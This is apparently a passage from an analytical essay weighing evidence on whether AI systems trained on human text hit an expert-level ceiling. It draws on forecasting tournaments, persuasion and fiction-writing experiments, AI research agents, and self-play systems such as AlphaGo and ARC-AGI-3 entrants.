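Despite the near-tie over 99 questions, either team could be slightly better. The spring interval implies that scores varied by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, one season is usually enough to detect a true advantage of five points. Detecting a one-point advantage would take about 2,600 questions, or 26 such seasons, so it could go unnoticed for years.

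The Pros and the bots also worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, which makes them a stronger opponent than ten people working alone. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, so they could use slightly later news, but they couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

### Superforecasters and market prices

ForecastBench results showed a similar near-tie in July 2026. Half of the benchmark's questions come from databases, such as stock price series, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system is from the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between Cassi's system and the superforecasters about 41 per cent of the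 time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with corresponding figures of about 15 per cent. The institute says the results fit AI matching the superforecasters better than AI surpassing them.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems answered later sets, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in objecting, but the institute itself concedes that its adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

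ForecastBench also shows entrants the market price for each market question, which is itself a forecast by a crowd with money at stake. *The Copier Line* (2026), by a pseudonymous analyst called Dominus, tests whether entrants add anything to that price. It found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

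The effect of seeing the price is large. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index,

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

on which always answering 50 per cent earns 50. On market questions, ForecastBench's own simple language models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. These models also had no access to current news, so the comparison says little about what they could do with research. It does mean that a good score on market questions may reflect the judgement of the traders more than that of the model.

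Two entries, the ones in dispute, improved on the market's Brier score: Cassi's system by 0.022 (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters' median, on only 57 questions, by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). The best AI and the best people therefore both seem to forecast slightly better than the market, but the evidence is not enough to rank them.

Results elsewhere are less favourable to AI. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past US Federal Reserve decisions and found that it predicted them about as well as the market did, but relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the same decisions. In interim results reported in The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026), AI systems predicted football matches better than the average human entrant, but both did worse than the betting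 odds.

Some developers report beating prediction markets with real money. One of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and such an extreme result among so many traders probably took both great skill and great luck.

### How the systems learned to forecast

Training on the outcomes of past questions uses what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, so it matters whether the leading systems were trained this way.

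| System | How it makes a forecast | Training on resolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's own bots | One language model, a fixed prompt and a news search; five forecasts combined | None by Metaculus |
| Cassi's system | Searches for evidence, then several models forecast and another weighs their reasoning | None described |
| GreeneiBot2, top bot of spring 2026 | Several research processes in parallel; combines repeated runs | None described |
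| Liang's Cup winner | Few details published | None described |
| Mantic's experimental model | An open model meant for use in a combination of four | Yes, with RL |
| Foresight-32B | A small open model | Yes |

Most of the leaders appear to combine general-purpose models with search. Training a model on outcomes does improve its forecasts. Mantic, a British startup, used reinforcement learning (RL) on resolved questions to raise an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 in a test on past Metaculus questions, matching Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On held-out questions, Foresight-32B beat a much larger Qwen model that received only a prompt, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.211. But according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, no small model trained this way matched the best general-purpose models of its time.

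Developers had trained the general-purpose models with RL on other tasks, so the models had not learned from text alone. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and every model scored better at the higher level. For GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If effort made no difference, all eight models would score better at the higher level about once in 256 trials, although the comparisons used the same questions and so were not fully independent. This suggests that skill at long reasoning, which developers teach largely on mathematics and code, carries over to forecasting, as Amodei would expect.

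Two things weaken this inference. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not disclose everything they train on, and they may have trained on resolved forecasting questions, which are an obvious source of rewards. Startups also give their bots snapshots of old news, rerun past questions and adjust the instructions until the forecasts improve. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the system still benefits from feedback about what happened.

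### Leaked answers and easy questions

Tests on past questions have produced several premature claims of parity with human forecasters. In one, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system's score included a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, and without the correction it was 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed. Search engines can also return articles written after the event, and telling a model to ignore what it already knows does not work well. FutureEval, the Cup and ForecastBench's regular rounds avoid these leaks because the systems forecast before the answers exist.

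The choice of questions is harder to defend. Tournaments favour events that resolve within months and have clear public records. About half of ForecastBench's market questions already have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which leaves forecasters little to judge. Good Judgment complains that questions such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup are nothing like the unprecedented situations its clients ask about.

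Performance on other kinds of question is largely unknown. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Nobody has had time to test them on forecasts of events many years away. Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 the top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. One such error is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction would suggest that the models have inherited a human bias that averaging can't remove.

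### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientists also make forecasts when they predict how an experiment will turn out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from the abstracts of recent papers. Each abstract came in two versions, the original and one with altered findings. Neuroscientists picked the original 63 per cent of the time, and language models picked it 81 per cent of the time on average.

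The researchers calculated how probable each version was under the model, token by token, and counted the more probable one as its answer, so the models never had to explain a choice. BrainBench therefore measured next-token prediction directly, and base models did better than versions tuned for conversation. This is the clearest case in forecasting of a system that learned by imitation and outperformed experts without any RL.

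Each neuroscientist answered alone, about work from across the field, while each model had read a large part of the literature, so the result does not show the models outperforming all the experts together. Abreu and colleagues' skill selection could produce much of the models' advantage. Choosing between two written findings is also easier than proposing one. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) later trained a network with only 124 million weights on neuroscience text. It reached expert level on the same test, so patterns in the literature seem to be enough for that level of performance.

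A later test left more for the forecaster to work out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on past outcomes and let it look up papers. It was right 64 per cent of the time on ideas about language processing, while human experts were right 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Strong models without that training also did no better than chance on the full test. The gain depended on learning from results, which is closer to what Silver and Sutton recommend than BrainBench is, though the model learned from records of other people's experiments and ran none itself.

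### What a ceiling would have made unlikely

The near-ties of 2026 are very weak evidence against a ceiling at expert level, because such a ceiling would still let a system catch up with the experts. They came somewhat earlier than projected. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected parity for late 2026, and Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its Pros in mid-2027, although that projection concerned single models with a standard prompt. Progress evidently did not slow as the systems approached human level. But a ceiling would slow progress at parity, and two seasons at parity are too few to show whether that is happening.

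If the bots stay level with the Pros for several years, the reason could be that both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Two equally accurate teams that disagree cannot both be at that limit, because the average of their forecasts would beat them both. The spring teams did disagree, but the spread of their scores implies that averaging their forecasts would have gained less than half a point. The tournament demonstrates no other room for improvement, so a plateau there would be weaker evidence of a ceiling on learning from human text than a plateau in chess ratings would be.

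A clear and repeated win over a team of top forecasters, on questions chosen in advance, would be very unlikely if learning from human text had a ceiling. No system has yet achieved this, though one season would usually be enough to detect a true lead of five points. The Cup victory is a poor substitute because a few lucky questions can decide it. BrainBench contradicts a ceiling set by individual experts, but not one set by the whole field.

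The results are stronger evidence against Sutton's claim that language models cannot predict what will happen. Suppose general-purpose models with search had a 20 per cent chance of matching the best human team by 2026 if that claim were true, and a 60 per cent chance if the foundation version were true. The near-ties would then triple the odds in favour of the foundation version. The factor would be smaller if the companies had trained those models on resolved questions, because part of the models' skill would then have come from the kind of experience Sutton recommends.

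## Persuasion, writing and research judgement, where no automatic check exists

A forecast can be scored once we know whether the event happened. There is no such test for whether a story is good, and a research plan can take years to show results, so developers who want to reward such work usually have to rely on someone's opinion of it. Silver and Sutton argue that rewarding an agent based on people's opinions, before any consequences are known, usually sets a ceiling on its performance, because the agent "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

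### What raters can and cannot reward

People can often recognise work they could not have produced. Someone who could never write a great novel may still be able to tell one from ordinary novels. If a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones this reader prefers, the model may come to write better than the reader, and perhaps better than any living novelist. The limit therefore depends on what raters can recognise, which may be far above what they can do.

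As with the chess players whose errors a network averaged, the limit comes from errors that raters share, not from random ones. Suppose 101 raters each pick the better of two drafts 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority will pick it about 98 per cent of the time. But if most of them dislike what makes that draft better, so that each picks it only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will pick it about 2 per cent of the time, and training on their votes would make the model worse.

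A system can seem superhuman on these tasks by influencing an audience more than any expert does, or by producing work that judges prefer to an expert's. Silver and Sutton can accept both results, because they count people's reactions to what an agent has done, such as sales and likes, as grounded rewards. A system would contradict them only if it learned solely from raters' opinions and still produced work that was better in a way those raters failed to notice.

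### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners, and published their plans beforehand. In the three experiments on opinions, each listener rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

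The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion over the control group (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
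| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Most of these leads come from an analysis that pools the experiments. In the debaters' experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points. Two four-hour coaching sessions, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and review their old conversations, cut that lead to 4.1 points. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, 4 below the AI average.

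The fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per listener and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The 14.7 pence difference is well established, but the ratio is much less certain. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and at the upper end the AI's effect would be less than twice theirs.

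When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Speed and volume

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed-down AI's conversations also lasted longer, averaging 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7, so it probably wrote about a quarter more words in total to achieve the same result.

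The unrestricted AI still counts as superhuman in its effect on an audience, because real conversations do not limit it to human typing speed. But its advantage did not require a strategy that people had failed to discover. At equal speed it matched the best human group, as we would expect if there were a ceiling at expert level. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the AI score averages models of different ages, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4. If there were a plateau, newer models would not improve on older ones at the restricted speed. In the ordinary opinion experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, consistently did best.

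Hackenburg and colleagues gave written instructions to the models as released, without training them further on changes of opinion or on donations. They do not describe how the developers had trained the models. If the developers had not trained on these outcomes either, the skill came from human text, general feedback and training on other tasks, as the foundation version predicts. If a developer had rewarded a model for changing users' minds, the result would be an example of learning from grounded rewards.

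The experiments also show that raters may notice few inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Training a system on these listeners' approval would therefore have done little to make it more accurate. This supports the mechanism behind Silver and Sutton's claim, and also shows that a measured consequence, such as a changed opinion, can fail to reflect a quality people care about, such as accuracy.

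### Fiction and literary prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models got the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

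The table gives the results as odds ratios. Values above 1 favour the AI and values below 1 favour the human writers.

| Readers and question | Models with instructions only | GPT-4o fine-tuned on one author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| MFA-trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |
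| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

These ratios exaggerate the differences if a reader takes them to mean "times more often". The ratio of 1.87 corresponds to a 58 per cent chance that an MFA-trained reader picks the AI passage. The odds are then 0.58/0.42 for the AI passage and 0.42/0.58 for the human one, and dividing the first by the second gives about 1.9. General readers judging quality had a 70 per cent chance of picking the AI passage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

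The fine-tuned models learned by imitation. Given a description of each passage, they practised reproducing the author's own words, with no reward for pleasing readers. The amount of text available for an author made little difference, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly brought out an ability GPT-4o already had. Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that had put MFA-trained readers off. These results count against the view that imitation had run out of gains in writing. GPT-4o is older than OpenAI's reasoning models, so reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics probably contributed little to the skill.

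However, the experiment did not compare the models with the authors they imitated. A model trained on all of Han Kang's books was compared with young writers who were also imitating her. Nobody can beat an author on closeness to that author's style, because the author sets the standard. The comparison of quality also rests on just 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one for each author. The models clearly beat skilled human imitators, but the experiment did not test whether learning from human text has a ceiling in principle.

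Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took a New York Times quiz comparing AI text with passages by famous authors, and that 54 per cent preferred the AI text. A forum post labelled a "hot take", *Problems with AI prose*, gives the split for each of the five pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 had rewritten each passage in its own voice. It won 65 per cent of the votes against the astronomer Carl Sagan, lost to Hilary Mantel with 44 per cent, and came within two points of an even split with Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Elizabeth Bishop. Without the Sagan pair, the AI's average on these figures is under 48 per cent. The model worked from the original each time, and a passage of a few sentences tests very little of what makes a novel good.

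The post mainly argues that readers missed the human writers' skill. Its author, who claims no literary training, finds a chain of reasoning in Mantel's passage, with each sentence supporting the one before, but finds none in the AI's version. A commenter disagrees and reads the AI passage as a deliberate play on hidden meanings. More votes would not settle this, because the two readers disagree about which qualities deserve votes.

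Comparing passages in pairs also hides how much a model's stories resemble each other. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding AI literature "both shallow and narrow". One team found that language models repeat plot elements from story to story, while different people rarely invent the same plot. A reader who sees one story at a time cannot notice the repetition, so a system trained on such readers' choices would not learn to avoid it.

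### When readers disagree with experts

Before fine-tuning, general readers thought the AI passages were better written than the human ones, while MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human ones. Training a model on general readers' preferences would therefore have moved it away from what the trained readers valued. If the trained readers are right about quality, this is a small-scale example of the problem Silver and Sutton describe, in which raters cannot reward a better strategy because they do not appreciate it.

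Trained readers may not be right. They agreed with one another much more than general readers did, but that agreement could come from having attended the same kind of programme. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and found that many doubted their own judgement after learning that they had chosen AI text. Some began to value writing for the writer's process and intentions, which a blind comparison of texts cannot measure. If judges change their standard once AI meets it, they may never reach a lasting verdict that AI has surpassed human writers.

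### Research judgement

Research is easier to check than writing but harder to check than mathematics. Anyone can check whether an experiment ran, but choosing a question worth asking and recognising when an approach has failed take judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model learned from.

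An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each of two papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and used hundreds of processor-hours on experiments. Their first ideas also resembled the original authors' early ideas. They went wrong when they dropped promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent most of its time on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work,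 an inference one reviewer called "a huge leap".

More computing resources would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. Speed and volume can explain the result in persuasion, but they did not make up for poor judgement here.

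Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. That knowledge can affect a verdict. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, found that both people and AI models favour literary passages presented as human work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known sceptics of runaway AI progress. Still, bias seems unlikely to have lowered an acceptable paper's score to a 1 or a 2, and the agents' own AI reviewers rejected the papers too.

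Conference reviewers who did not know a paper's origin have accepted some AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues mention a system that submitted three manuscripts to a workshop, which accepted one, and a paper that people had helped prepare, which a major language conference accepted. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so a developer who submits enough papers will eventually get one accepted.

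### Rubrics and model graders

Developers can also use RL on tasks without a verifier by having a model do the grading. An expert might write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and a second model then marks each answer against the list. If item *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and the answer earns the mark *s*ⱼ on it, the reward is

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

Suppose a rubric for stories gives two points for fresh language, one for a consistent point of view and one for an ending that follows from the plot. A story that breaks the point of view to brilliant effect scores three out of four, or 0.75. A story that breaks it by accident gets the same score if both earn all the other points, because the rubric's author set the penalty before seeing either story.

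A grader with a general sense of quality is more flexible. How far it can take a model depends on the kind of errors it makes. Suppose a model writes *n* drafts, the grader picks the one it likes best, and the grader's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen draft is better than the average one by

ρ × *m*ₙ

standard deviations, where *m*ₙ is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws. For 100 drafts, *m*ₙ is about 2.5. A perfect grader therefore gains 2.5 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.5 gains 1.25. The weaker grader could match the perfect one's result, but it would need about two million drafts. Errors of this kind make progress expensive, as in a practical ceiling, without stopping it. Progress stops only if the grader gives the same score to everything above some level, or begins to prefer worse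 work.

Kirgis and colleagues' results show how hard it is to find out whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. If they can, their verdicts could serve as a reward for RL. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts raised later, and the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The AI reviewers were also too lenient, mostly recommending a "weak reject". To test whether they can tell the difference, researchers would have to give them excellent papers as well as poor ones.

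A model used as a grader may also favour writing like its own, so that writer and grader change in the same direction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this on 1,389 very short stories from seven versions of two small models, saved at different stages of training. Training after pretraining made the models' writing more predictable but hardly changed how strongly they favoured predictable writing when judging. This is mildly encouraging for using model graders, although results from models with about 7 billion weights may not hold for much larger ones.

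Researchers already apply RL to creative writing. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, cites *Writing-Zero*, which aims to bring verifiable rewards to tasks that lack them, and a method that mixes several rewards. Suppose a model were trained only against graders of this kind, and readers who had no part in its training judged its writing better than the best novelists'. That would be strong evidence against Silver and Sutton's claim. Because the graders' standards would have come from human text, this result would also favour the view of pretraining as a general method. If the model instead stalled near the level of good professional writing, and improved further only with rewards from real readers, Silver and Sutton would be right.

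### Skill carried over from checkable tasks

Amodei expects RL on mathematics and code to also improve work that no program can check. Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence for this in two pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off, in which the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Developers teach long reasoning largely on checkable problems, so its benefit to research suggests that some of the skill carries over. But the agents showed the same failures of judgement with reasoning as without it, so thoroughness seems to have carried over more than a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

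To measure this properly, researchers could train a copy of a base model with RL on mathematics and code alone, then ask experts to compare the two models' essays and research plans without knowing which is which. Both models would first need the same light training in following instructions, since otherwise the experts might prefer one merely because it answered the question. A large gain from RL would favour the foundation version only modestly, because Silver and Sutton could say that the gain began with experience. They cite an argument that even a single reward signal, optimised very effectively, may be enough to produce broad intelligence. If RL led only to tidier prose and fewer mistakes, good judgement would have to come from something else.

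When models had to predict which of two research ideas would work better, reasoning skill alone was not enough to beat chance. The model that did beat chance had trained on the outcomes of past experiments, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

### Testing for quality that raters miss

Where human opinion is the only standard, it is unclear what it would mean for a story to be better than anyone can tell. Later readers might come to admire a work that today's readers dismiss, but researchers running an experiment cannot wait for them, and their admiration might reflect a change in fashion. Grounded rewards would not solve this problem either, because a system rewarded by book sales would learn what sells, whether or not it is better writing.

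The claim is easier to test on a task with a right answer that the raters do not know, such as choosing a chess move. Researchers could take two copies of a network that plays at club level and reward one according to club players' opinions of its moves, given before the game continues, and the other according to the results of its games. If the first copy levelled off where club players stop recognising better moves, while the second kept improving, that would support the idea that human ratings impose a ceiling. If the first copy kept improving, it would have learned strategies that no single rater could appreciate. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with stronger raters to see whether the plateau rose.

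Research allows a slower version of the same test. Experts could rate many AI-written proposals without knowing their origin, and other teams could carry out a random sample, including some with the lowest ratings. If the low-rated proposals succeeded more often than the experts expected, the experts would have missed their quality, and a system trained on those ratings would have learned not to make such proposals.

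### A ceiling or a lag

Systems do less well at these tasks than in mathematics. If expert raters set a ceiling, a system should stop improving at roughly the level where experts can no longer tell good work from better work. The research agents failed well below that level, making mistakes that the experts, and even the agents' AI reviewers, spotted easily. The limits of human raters don't prevent a developer from rewarding an agent for running a proper experiment before it drops an idea. For research, the evidence points to a lag or a gap in training, and it is too early to call it a ceiling.

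AI systems have already surpassed experts at persuasion. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and an earlier debating system could not match professionals. Measured by effect on an audience, progress did not stop at expert level. However, systems only tied with experts at human speed, which leaves open whether progress in the quality of argument has stopped. The writing studies used different judges, models and opponents, so their results cannot be combined to show whether progress is levelling off.

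The odds would move most if a system did clearly superhuman work on a task that only human judgement can assess, without grounded rewards for that task. None of these results shows this, because persuasion has a measurable outcome and the win in literary prose was over imitators. Much of the persuasion result came from speed, which both views allow, so suppose the result had a 50 per cent chance under the practical ceiling and 70 per cent under the foundation version. It would then multiply the odds in favour of the foundation version by only 1.4.

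Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers, and a series of such tests could show whether models' research judgement is only lagging behind their mathematics or has a ceiling. If it is only lagging, scores should keep rising as models improve on checkable tasks, even if nobody trains them on the outcomes of research. If scores rise to the level of an ordinary accepted paper and stay there while the same models keep solving harder mathematical problems, a ceiling becomes the better explanation. Reviewers would need to see human papers mixed in with AI papers, and the scale would need to allow scores higher than the best papers receive.

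## Systems that learn mainly from their own experience

A program can practise Go without human judgement because every game ends with a winner, whereas judges of fiction may never agree on what makes a story good. In board games, systems that learned from their own play have overtaken systems that began with human examples. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models too.

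### Go and chess without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a network that predicted the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. In each position, the program used its current network to search ahead. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had favoured, and to predict who would win. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

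To measure how useful human games were for training, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted about 60 per cent of moves correctly in games it had not seen, compared with about 50 per cent for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught network was beating the human-trained one within a day of training. After three days it won by 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Predicting experts' moves is a different skill from playing well, because a good imitator also predicts the experts' habitual mistakes.

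The comparison did not hold data or compute equal. AlphaGo Zero generated about 4.9 million games in those three days, far more than the human collection contained. The comparison therefore shows that experience can overtake imitation in Go, but not that it does so with the same data and compute.

AlphaGo Master is a better test of Sutton's claim that a human starting point becomes a handicap. It used the same kind of network and training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so the human games may explain only part of the gap.

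AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Another successor, MuZero, reached similar strength without being given the rules to plan with, because it learned from play how each move changes the game. This partly answers the objection that such systems only plan with rules they already know.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, shows that human data does not always hold a system back. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to reach the level of the game's top players. StarCraft offers so many possible actions that random play almost never wins, so a program starting from nothing would have received almost no reward, as would an untrained language model.

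### Why the method stayed in simulations

Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind never moved from closed simulations to open-ended problems, whose rewards are many and seem ill-defined. A board game has a clear reward, a program can easily restart it millions of times, and in self-play the opponent always matches the learner's strength.

Physical experiments lack these advantages. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, said that an RL system could in principle learn to control the magnets that steer the collider's protons, but one bad mistake would melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that RL works well when trials are fast and essentially free, but even harmless physical experiments take time and money. Silver agreed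 that RL is not always the right solution, and recommended it where a system can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

A general method can still produce narrow agents. AlphaZero used one method for three games but trained a separate network for each, so its chess network could not play Go. DeepMind came closer to a general agent with AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA trained by RL on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, without human text, and could then work out new tasks in that world about as quickly as people. AdA gained broad abilities from experience alone, but only within one simulator.

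### Games that nobody explains

Sutton exempts mathematics from his criticism of language models because its rules are known in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the player must discover the rules. The test is a collection of new video games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the goal or what the keys do. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from books is of little direct use.

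These games test Sutton's view more fairly than an exam would, because a system has to learn what its actions do by taking them. They are still closed problems, since each game is a small program with a definite way to win.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

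An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ten members of the public try each game to set the human standard, and the designers keep a game only if at least two finish it. A perfect score therefore means matching a fairly good beginner, so the test cannot show whether a system would level off above or below the best people.

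### The small network that won the preview

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize released three sample games and ran a 30-day competition that judged entries on three hidden games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that a small network that learned by playing beat every entry built on a language model.

| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns during play | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
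| Fluxonian | Language model with a purpose-built programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states with a small learned network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random actions and a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |

StochasticGoose, from the team Tufa Labs, learned to predict which actions would change the image on the screen and tried those more often. In one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which objects responded. Its network changed as it played and had no human games to copy, so it learned almost entirely from its own experience.

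StochasticGoose was also slow, using about 14,200 actions for each level it completed, six times as many as Fluxonian. The organisers concluded that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search. Only eight entries, built by outside developers in a month, reached the hidden games, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest language models of the time.

For the full test, ARC Prize checked that random play would almost never complete a level. When it tests frontier models, it also stops an attempt at five times the human number of actions. A network that needs thousands of clicks to understand a level would fail under that limit. Sutton could object that the limit favours systems that start with prior knowledge, and the people who set the human standard did have a lifetime of experience of objects and movement. For a fair comparison, an experience-first system would need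 similar preparation, perhaps from practice in thousands of other games.

Tufa Labs then changed its approach. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team won the first prize awarded during the 2026 competition with The Duck, a program that uses Alibaba's pretrained Qwen model with 27 billion weights. The Duck treats a game as a programming problem and studies the grid by writing and running code. The team attributed its gains to better base models and the model's ability to read images, and found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse. The second and third prizes also went to pretrained models. Both entries adapted the organisers' template for language models, so convenience may explain some of the shift. But the 2025 winners had good reason to keep their own method if they thought it would win again.

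### Scores of pretrained models

The best official scores rose rapidly in 2026. The later figures come from two ARC Prize Foundation pages, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | One short prompt for all models, no tools supplied | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Score verified by ARC Prize | 30.16% |
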